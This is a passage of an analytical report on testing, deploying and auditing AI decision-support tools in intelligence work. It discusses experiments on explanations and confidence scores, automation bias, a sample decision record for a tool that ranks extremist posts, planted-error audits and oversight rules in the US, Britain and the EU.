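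- One group saw a conventional explanation, in which the tool highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it.
- Another saw arguments for and against various provisions, with none selected in advance. This design follows a proposal by Miller, who calls it evaluative AI.
- The third worked without AI.

For each participant who had the AI tool, it was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the conventional version highlighted the wrong provision, and the evaluative version gave the stronger arguments for that provision.

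| | Conventional explanation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments made people far less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. They also slowed people down and may have made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right, although that 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

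Which design is better therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong. If *e* is the tool's error rate, the expected accuracy is

conventional explanation: 86.7 − 40.7*e*

arguments for and against: 82.0 − 8.0*e*

The two are equal when *e* is about 0.14. On these figures, a tool that is wrong more than one time in seven should show arguments, and a more accurate tool should make a recommendation. The break-even point is very uncertain because it depends on the 4.7-point difference, which is also very uncertain. People might also pay less attention to the arguments if the tool were nearly always right.

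The arguments helped most when the wrong advice was a near miss, such as the provision on incitement to crime for a post that was really hate speech. Other wrong advice was too broad or plainly irrelevant. The paper says the arguments helped with all three kinds, but its statistical estimates imply almost no benefit when the advice was irrelevant, probably because most people could see that it was wrong anyway. The estimate that arguments raised the odds of a correct answer about tenfold applies only to near misses. Across all the wrong advice, arguments made the odds 3.3 times as high.

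An analyst would worry most about near misses, because a reason that is almost right is easy to accept. But the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation. No group saw a highlighted provision without a reason, so people may have followed the highlighting and ignored the reason. The paper's main results also omit the accuracy of the group without AI. If that group was also right 74% of the time, the arguments neither helped nor harmed accuracy when the AI was wrong.

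Better choices didn't come with better written reasons: two trained raters scored the reasons for depth, coverage of the legal points, proportionality and overall quality, and found no reliable difference among the three groups. The results therefore don't support the abstract's claim that conventional explanations can make the reasons worse. When the AI's advice was too broad, 92% of people who saw arguments recommended a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those who saw a conventional explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the arguments made people more restrained.

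A counter-extremism unit would recognise some of these posts, but its staff would know the law much better than the participants did. They might spot a near miss without help, and then the arguments would mainly slow them down. The researchers also excluded some participants who had reported harmless posts, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms, which take up most of a reviewer's time when extremist material is rare.

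### Image analysts and an invented explanation

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports two pairs of experiments for the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. Hood worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, and recruited 75 analysts with experience of that work. The 47 who finished had spent an average of eight years in the job.

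The participants counted four-door cars in four blurry satellite images. Two other image analysts had already counted them, agreed on 92%, and settled the rest by discussion. All the participants received advice from an AI tool. Half saw only its count, such as "4". The others saw a table of results from six statistical models, with scores for how well each fitted the data, and were told to look for the model with the lowest scores. Hood treats the table as the more explainable version, although many people would find the single number easier to understand.

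Analysts who saw the table made fewer errors, with an average error score of 3.9 compared with 6.1 for the others (p = 0.03). This isn't evidence that seeing a model's reasons helps analysts, because there was no model and Hood had invented the tool's output. The advice was a random number from a range centred on the correct count, and according to Hood it was unrelated to the right answer for any particular participant.

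The analysts did better with an explanation that contained no information about whether the advice was right. None of the three premises explains this. Perhaps the table made them count more carefully, or perhaps six conflicting numbers made them doubt the tool and look again. Hood had expected the table to make people more engaged in the task, but the measurements didn't support this. The table also didn't significantly change how much the analysts followed the advice. More than a third of those recruited dropped out, so the two groups could also have differed by chance.

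Only one of Hood's four experiments let people choose how much explanation to see. Its participants, business analysts and editors from the intelligence agencies, counted errors in a passage of text. They all learned to use both formats, and then Hood let some choose a format and assigned one to the rest. Those who could choose were more accurate, whichever format they picked. They were also more engaged and disliked the tool less.

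Hood concludes that giving people a choice may matter more than giving them more explanation. This result is appealing because a choice of settings is easy to build. It also fits the counting experiment, since in both cases people improved for reasons that had little to do with understanding the model. But if a choice improves accuracy by making people feel involved, the effect could wear off after a few weeks of daily use, and a single session can't show whether it does.

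### Telling people how sure the AI is

A confidence score is a very short explanation. It doesn't say why the model gave an answer, but it could tell analysts when to check. Suppose the tool in the example of 100 cases shows high confidence in 20 of its 34 disagreements with the analyst, and is right in 18 of those 20. It is right in only 4 of the other 14. An analyst who gives way only when the tool's confidence is high adopts 18 corrections and loses 2 correct answers, for a score of

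70 + 18 − 2 = 86

The analyst scored 78 without the confidence score, and the AI alone scored 80. If the tool's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, following the same rule would give about 76. Evaluators can check whether the two are related by grouping past cases by stated confidence and counting how many answers were right at each level.

Even an accurate score is easy to misread. If a tool is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, an analyst who disagrees with it might think there is a 90% chance of being wrong. But the analyst's own view is evidence too. For yes-or-no questions on which the two make mistakes independently, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

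c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + a(1 − c)]

where c is the AI's accuracy at that level of confidence and a is the analyst's accuracy.

| Analyst's accuracy alone | Chance that a 90%-confident AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 70% | 79% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |

A novice should usually defer to this tool and a very good specialist usually shouldn't, even when both are told that it is "90% confident". Training could include this calculation, using each team's results on solved cases.

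The wording of a score can also affect people. In Hood's other pair of experiments, 103 and then 157 online workers played film executives and decided from a poster whether to make a film. An AI tool advised them either in words ("likely") or in numbers ("75-percent probability"). For some participants, the format changed between the practice rounds and the real ones.

Hood also made some participants feel like experts by giving them tips that helped in a short test, and gave the others useless tips. In the first experiment, those given helpful tips rated their expertise at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, and those given useless tips rated theirs at 1.6. Participants who considered themselves non-experts accepted more of the AI's recommendations when the format had changed. This result was borderline in the first experiment, where Hood reports p = 0.07 but the published test statistic implies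 about 0.046. A similar but smaller pattern appeared in the second experiment.

Hood had expected an unfamiliar format to make people more suspicious. Participants' own reports of how much they had relied on the tool accounted for the extra acceptance, so Hood describes it as a conscious choice, but people's explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence for that. The task also had no right answers beyond matching popular opinion, so the extra acceptance wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, an agency that switches a tool from words to percentages should check whether its newest analysts start accepting more of its advice. Hood recommends standard interfaces, but analysts could still choose their format as long as it then stays the same.

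Decision-makers have a harder task than analysts because they see only the finished assessment. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) examines how to inform them. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) wrote the report for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The report recommends a layered approach, in which the assessment itself makes sense to a reader with no technical knowledge and details of a system's performance and limits are available to readers who want them. It also recommends short expert briefings before important decisions that depend on AI.

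Putting technical detail in a second layer keeps the judgement prominent, but a minister may never ask for that layer. Important limits, such as a model's poor record on one language, therefore belong in the assessment itself. Analysts also shouldn't copy a tool's score into the text as if it were their own estimate. A translation tool may be 90% confident that a sergeant said the garrison would mutiny, while the analyst thinks a mutiny unlikely because the sergeant has exaggerated before. A reader who saw only "90%" could take it as the chance of a mutiny.

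Evaluators could test how descriptions of the AI's role and reliability affect officials by giving two groups the same assessment with different descriptions, then asking how likely the event is and which part of the evidence is weakest. If officials give higher estimates when they learn that AI was involved, even though the evidence is the same, the wording is misleading them.

Training may help people use such information. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports research in which West Point cadets learned to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. A drop in the number of wrong answers cadets accepted would not by itself show that their scepticism was appropriate, because a course that taught them to reject everything would have the same effect.

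### Three designs for an analyst's screen

Besides adding a reason to a recommendation, developers can ask analysts for their own judgement first, present evidence for and against several answers, or show the quality of the sources next to each claim.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Analysts see the AI's answer before they have thought about the case | The analyst has to do the full assessment |
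| Evidence for and against | A single recommendation discourages people from considering others | Slower decisions, and weak arguments may look stronger than they are |
| Visible source quality | Fluent text hides poor sourcing | Someone has to grade the sources and keep the grades up to date |

Asking analysts for a judgement before they see the tool's output preserves their independent view, and the calculation above shows how valuable that view can be. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance. They also note that such designs often take more effort and make tools less pleasant to use. An analyst can't assess a million posts before looking at the flags, so this design suits a few important judgements better than triage. Giving an answer first could also make analysts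 defend a poor one.

Showing evidence for and against has the best direct support, from the German experiment, but only for choosing among legal categories. It might suit a question such as whether unpaid soldiers will mutiny or desert. However, a model would still generate the arguments, and it can write a plausible case for almost anything. Testers should include cases where one side has no good evidence and check whether the tool's output indicates this. If the tool produces three points for each side regardless, analysts may conclude that a clear case is finely balanced.

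Source quality is often easier to check than a model's reasoning. An analyst may not be able to tell why a model predicts a mutiny, but can see that the prediction depends on one sergeant and a newspaper that may have relied on him. This design also doesn't require the model to describe its own reasoning correctly, because the software can take dates and source grades directly from the records. Showing the age of the entry would have been useful in Minab. The design won't help if a grade is wrong, and good grades, like citations, may reassure analysts who don't open the documents.

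A tool could combine these designs by having analysts enter a provisional judgement, then showing them the evidence for and against it, with the date and source of each item. But each part takes time and screen space, so evaluators should test them separately before combining them.

They should also expect to need more analysts than most units can spare. Suppose a new design raises the share of correct answers when the advice is wrong from 46% to 74%, as the arguments did in the German experiment. If each analyst sees one wrong suggestion, a trial needs about 45 analysts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an improvement half that size would take nearly 200 per group. A unit with 20 analysts would have to show each of them several wrong suggestions.

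## Deciding on deployment and checking the tool afterwards

A trial produces a score for one task, one version of a tool and one group of analysts. Whoever approves the tool has to use that score to decide which specific task the tool may be used for, what people must check, and how many errors would end its use. Managers should set those limits before deployment, because once a unit depends on a tool, they can explain away each bad result.

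### From test results to permission

The tool's accuracy on the agency's own material shows which tasks it could do. If its explanations fail the faithfulness tests, analysts shouldn't treat them as a reason to accept its output. Human review counts as a safeguard only if reviewers caught most of the planted errors in a trial and will have as much time in daily work as they had then. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from the Technology Advisory Panel of IPCO, the British watchdog on surveillance powers, asks whether human inspection is achievable given the volume of results and the speed at which they arrive.

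Some output is also harder to check. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for all-source analysts, distinguishes work that AI only speeds up from results that analysts could not have produced on their own. An analyst can check a machine translation by having a linguist translate a sample, but nobody can repeat a search for patterns in a million records by hand. The decision to permit that kind of tool therefore has to depend more on testing and less on review.

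### A decision record for a tool that ranks posts

Suppose a counter-extremism unit monitors 60 public channels that produce about 10,000 posts a week, and its analysts have time to read 2,000 of them. To test a ranking tool, two analysts read every post from one past week, which takes each of them about 83 hours at 30 seconds a post. A third analyst settles their disagreements, and the final total is 100 calls for violence. The tool ranks 90 of these among its top 1,500 posts, whereas reading 2,000 posts at random would find about 20. The unit might then write this record.

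| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Tool | Version 2.1, with the settings used in the test |
| Permitted task | Choose which English-language posts from the 60 channels analysts read |
| Forbidden uses | Scoring, comparing or listing people; copying scores into case files; passing scores to another model |
| Evidence | 90 of 100 calls for violence in the top 1,500 posts (95% confidence interval 83–94%); reviewers missed 4 of 60 planted posts |
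| Not tested | Images, other languages, the weeks after an attack |
| Human checks | Analysts read the top 1,500 posts and a random 500 of the others, mixed together and without scores; a second analyst reads the original post before anyone opens a file on its author |
| Error limits | At most 5 calls for violence among the random posts in four weeks; at most 9 of 60 planted posts missed in a quarter |
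| Pause | Either limit exceeded, an unannounced change to the model, or any forbidden use |
| Withdrawal | A re-test finds fewer than 80 of 100 known calls for violence in the top 1,500, or nobody can correct the fault within eight weeks |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the model, material or staff change substantially |
| Responsible | The head of the unit; a tester outside the unit holds the answer key |

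Analysts don't see the scores because they might skim the random posts if they did, and those posts are the only check on what the tool misses. The tool's highlighted phrases also stay hidden until the analyst has recorded a label, because the test gave no evidence that they help. Mixing the posts delays the most urgent ones, so a unit that expects an imminent attack might read the top 100 first and accept a slightly weaker check.

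A written rule against using the tool to assess people is not enough, because an analyst could still count how many of an author's posts ranked highly and treat the total as a measure of danger. In the test week, 1,410 of the 9,900 harmless posts ranked in the top 1,500, so a harmless post had about a 14% chance of ranking highly. Someone who wrote 50 harmless posts that week would have had about seven in the top group, which would look alarming in a case file. The software should therefore not sort or total scores by author, and the unit should log any attempt to export the scores.

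The boundary has some support in earlier advice to British intelligence. ITPro's *UK spies need AI to counter cyber threats, says GCHQ report* describes a 2020 report on AI that Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva wrote for the defence think tank RUSI. They expected systems that predict individual behaviour to be of limited value for assessing threats, but thought that flagging items for human review would probably make analysis more efficient. This was a judgement rather than a measurement. But no study since has shown that risk assessments of extremists predict later violence, so the unit would have no reliable set of correct answers for testing a tool that scored people.

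### Why a result expires

The record includes the tool's version and settings because a supplier can change either without renaming the product. Individual answers can change even if the overall score stays the same, so testers should compare the old and new versions case by case.

| What changes | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier updates it, or someone edits its instructions | Run the stored test cases again |
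| Data | The unit adds channels in another language | Label a new random sample |
| Adversary | Members invent slang or write posts to avoid detection | Add recent cases chosen by specialists |
| Users | New staff arrive, or experienced staff stop checking | Repeat the planted-error test |

A change to another system can have the same effect. If the unit translates posts before ranking them, a new translation model alters the text the ranking tool receives. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, a summary of the statute on AI in US intelligence, agencies' policies must cover the tracking of linked systems when models change.

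Stored test cases are easy to run again but go out of date. They contain last year's slang, and developers may have tuned the tool on them. The unit should keep some old cases so that it can compare versions of the tool, and add new ones at every re-test.

### Auditing what the tool rejected

Each week the unit's analysts read 500 of the 8,500 posts outside the top group. If the tool still misses 10 calls for violence a week, they will find on average

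500 × 10 / 8,500 ≈ 0.6 a week, or 2.4 in four weeks.

If the tool's recall falls from 90% to 70%, it will miss 30 calls for violence a week, and the analysts will find about 7 of the missed calls in four weeks. The record therefore requires a pause if they find 6 or more in that time. If the tool still works as well as it did in the test, they will find that many by chance in about 3% of four-week periods. If its recall has fallen to 70%, they will find that many in about 71% of periods, and at least once in two periods about 91% of the time. These figures assume that analysts recognise every call for violence they read, so a real audit would be a little less sensitive.

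The audit is practical because one in 100 posts on these channels calls for violence. It would reveal little on the open web, where such posts are far rarer.

### Planted errors and overruled advice

A tester checks the reviewers by adding 20 posts with known answers to the queue each month. Some are old calls for violence with the names and places changed, and others are harmless posts with violent vocabulary. Reviewers who miss 7%, as in the trial, would very rarely exceed the limit of 9 missed posts in a quarter, while reviewers whose miss rate had risen to 25% would exceed it about 95% of the time. Someone with the answer key has to be on duty, because an analyst who believes a planted threat may call the police.

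Tools that give advice on each case need a different log, one that records when analysts overrule the tool. Suppose analysts overruled a tool in 10% of cases in January and 4% in June. The tool may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking. If an independent audit finds that the tool was still wrong in 10% of cases in June, the analysts accepted at least 6 wrong answers in every 100 cases, even if they were right every time they overruled it. Auditors should therefore examine a random sample of accepted advice as well as the overruled cases. Managers shouldn't use the log to rank staff, or analysts will learn to agree with the tool.

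### The American directive and its missing foundation

ODNI's directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has applied across US intelligence agencies since 17 January 2025. Under it, staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must approve each tool for a given use, audit it periodically, and test for unexpected changes in its performance. They must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

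These rules are consistent with the evidence above, but they leave the difficult decisions to each agency. The directive sets no maximum error rate and lets agencies decide how often to re-test. Agencies can also waive the minimum risk practices if they report the waiver within three days. Staff must be able to reject wrong advice, but no rule requires anyone to measure how often they do. The directive also exempts tests used to decide whether to buy a tool, so it sets no standard for the trial that the first approval may depend on.

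The directive took its minimum risk practices from a 2024 national security memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, but doesn't mention ICD 505. The duties written into the directive itself presumably continue until ODNI replaces them, but it is unclear whether the practices taken from the 2024 memorandum still apply. The new memorandum ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, by early September, and standard methods for testing and evaluation within 120 days, by early October.

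The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would prevent silent updates. But it also calls for the most advanced models to be in use "without delay", and each new model makes evaluators' previous test results less relevant. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying only lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum does keep agency heads accountable for civil liberties, but the strength of the protections will depend largely on the detailed policies, one part of which will be a classified annex.

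### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects how public authorities use surveillance powers. IPCO (2025) said it mainly wants to know how AI may increase the number of people authorities can investigate and change the intrusion on privacy. To answer, the unit in the example could compare how many authors it opened files on each month before and after it adopted the tool.

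A decision record could also include the questions IPCO's advisory panel asks about who decides how often to re-test the tool, whether operators can halt it partway through, and whether its results feed another model with no human in between. The panel's document is an aid to thinking, not IPCO policy or the legal test of proportionality.

British guidance on wording assessments was also incomplete when the Turing Institute studied decision-makers for the country's intelligence bodies. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, from that project, recommended that the official who sets professional standards for assessment define common terms for uncertainty in work that uses AI. The decision-makers trusted such work more when intelligence from other, interpretable sources supported it.

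The EU's AI Act goes further on human oversight than either country's guidance, but it excludes much of the work of intelligence services. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard its output or stop the system. High-risk uses in law enforcement include assessing the risk that a person will offend, so whether a tool ranks documents or assesses people can also have legal consequences.

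National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these law enforcement systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 2(3) of the Act, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, preserves member states' powers over national security and excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act can therefore cover a police unit's use of a tool but not an intelligence service's use of the same tool.

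Regulators will find the duty on automation bias hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with such requirements. An agency can show that its staff attended a course on automation bias, but they may know about it and still follow wrong advice. Results from planted-error tests would be much better evidence.

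### The 2026 debate among intelligence professionals

*Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, published several competing proposals in 2026. A plan in the June issue aimed to keep human reasoning at the centre of analysis by having analysts mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used. Agencies would protect dissent and devil's advocacy, use several models so that analysts don't all reach the same answer, train staff in the limits of AI, and keep audit logs to investigate mistakes.

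Labels that mark a model's contribution to a report are useful for investigating a mistake later, but they are hard to apply. A model that suggested how to frame a question may have influenced every paragraph, even if the analyst wrote them all. Agencies should keep the output and the model's version along with the prompt, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in 1 of every 1,000 cases on average. If they learned the same errors from similar data, that could rise to up to 100 of every 1,000. Evaluators can count the shared errors on cases with known answers before anyone treats agreement between models as confirmation. Of the five proposals, the audits are the most strongly justified, because they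 would show whether the other four work.

Martin describes intelligence as a delegation by policymakers and applies the same idea to AI in analysis. Treating the use of AI as delegation at least makes managers decide what they are handing over and who answers for it, as the decision record does. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, wants much broader change and warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete without new investments and policies.

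Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, warns of the opposite danger in *Judgment Under Tempo*. Edmondson argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. If so, a two-hour trial will miss it. An agency would have to track forecast accuracy for a year or more and compare teams that adopted a platform early with those that adopted it late.

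The disagreement is partly about what agencies lose by waiting. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article, argues that decision-makers will bypass the agencies for commercial services if standards don't catch up. It calls for faster methods but also stricter ones, including records of the data, prompts and reasons for choosing a model. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable log of the analysis, including the alternatives the analyst considered. Such a log would be valuable if it recorded what analysts did, but if a model wrote the list of rejected hypotheses afterwards, auditors would have a plausible account that might not match the actual analysis.

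None of these papers tests its proposal on working analysts. Agencies can still move faster with some tools than with others. They could deploy the ranking tool within weeks because its task is narrow and its errors are measurable. A tool that drafts key judgements needs a much longer test.

### Loss of analytic skill

The record's rule for pausing the tool depends on analysts still being able to do the work without it. Warren and colleagues recommend a plan to guard against skill loss, and suggest building datasets on which analysts can practise recognising useful information. They treat skill loss as a risk but don't measure it.

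Budzyń and colleagues, in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study didn't assign doctors at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed, so AI is a likely but unproven cause of the drop. The result may also apply less to judging an army's loyalty than to scanning satellite images, which is more like spotting a growth on a screen.

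Evidence on language models is less direct. Defense One (2026) quotes researchers who warn that these models can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive strategies they need for rare exceptions. It also reports a Wharton study in which users scrutinised results less and less, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. That behaviour might lead to a loss of skill, but users who stop checking results may still be able to check them if they lose access to the tool.

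An agency can check whether analysts' unaided accuracy is falling by having them work on solved cases without the tool twice a year. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 answers in each round, or 29 short cases for each of ten analysts. New recruits who have always worked with AI need a different comparison because they have no earlier unaided scores. The agency can compare their unaided results with those of recruits who reached the same stage before the tool arrived, if it tested those earlier recruits at the time. Agencies that have not yet deployed a tool widely should collect those scores now.

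### What secrecy hides and what agencies can publish

Outsiders usually can't repeat these tests. ICD 505 requires that an agency's own staff can review and verify its audits, but doesn't give the public that access. In Britain, IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page says that much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has the clearance to see more, but it has complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its resources and remit (ISC, 2025).

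An inspector can still disclose a good deal about how intelligence agencies use AI, as a New Zealand review shows. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, the public summary of that classified review, Horsley (2026) reports that neither of the country's two intelligence agencies had let AI make decisions or relied on its output to make them. The agencies used AI for tasks such as sorting large amounts of data for analysts. Horsley also found that guidance was scattered across the agencies' document systems and that there were gaps in how the agencies described risks.

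The summary is less informative about whether human review works. Horsley had the impression that both agencies understood the need for a person to verify the output, but the public version gives no figures on how many errors reviewers catch. It omits technical capabilities and operations, as the law requires, but a figure for how many planted errors reviewers caught might not have revealed either.

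Agencies have reason to hide some results. If a service published its tool's recall for each language, extremists could switch to the one it handles worst. They would learn much less from how many analysts took part in a trial, how experienced they were, how evaluators set the answers, how much of the advice was wrong, and what share of the planted errors the analysts caught. The studies of British crime analysts and American image analysts disclosed many such details about people who do secret work.

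For the most sensitive tools, an inspector with security clearance could keep a private set of test cases, run them after every major update, and publish only whether the tool and its reviewers stayed within limits agreed in advance. Horsley sees an opportunity to build independent oversight procedures into the agencies' systems while adoption is still early. Adding them later would be harder, because inspectors can't audit rejected items or overruled advice if the agencies haven't kept them.
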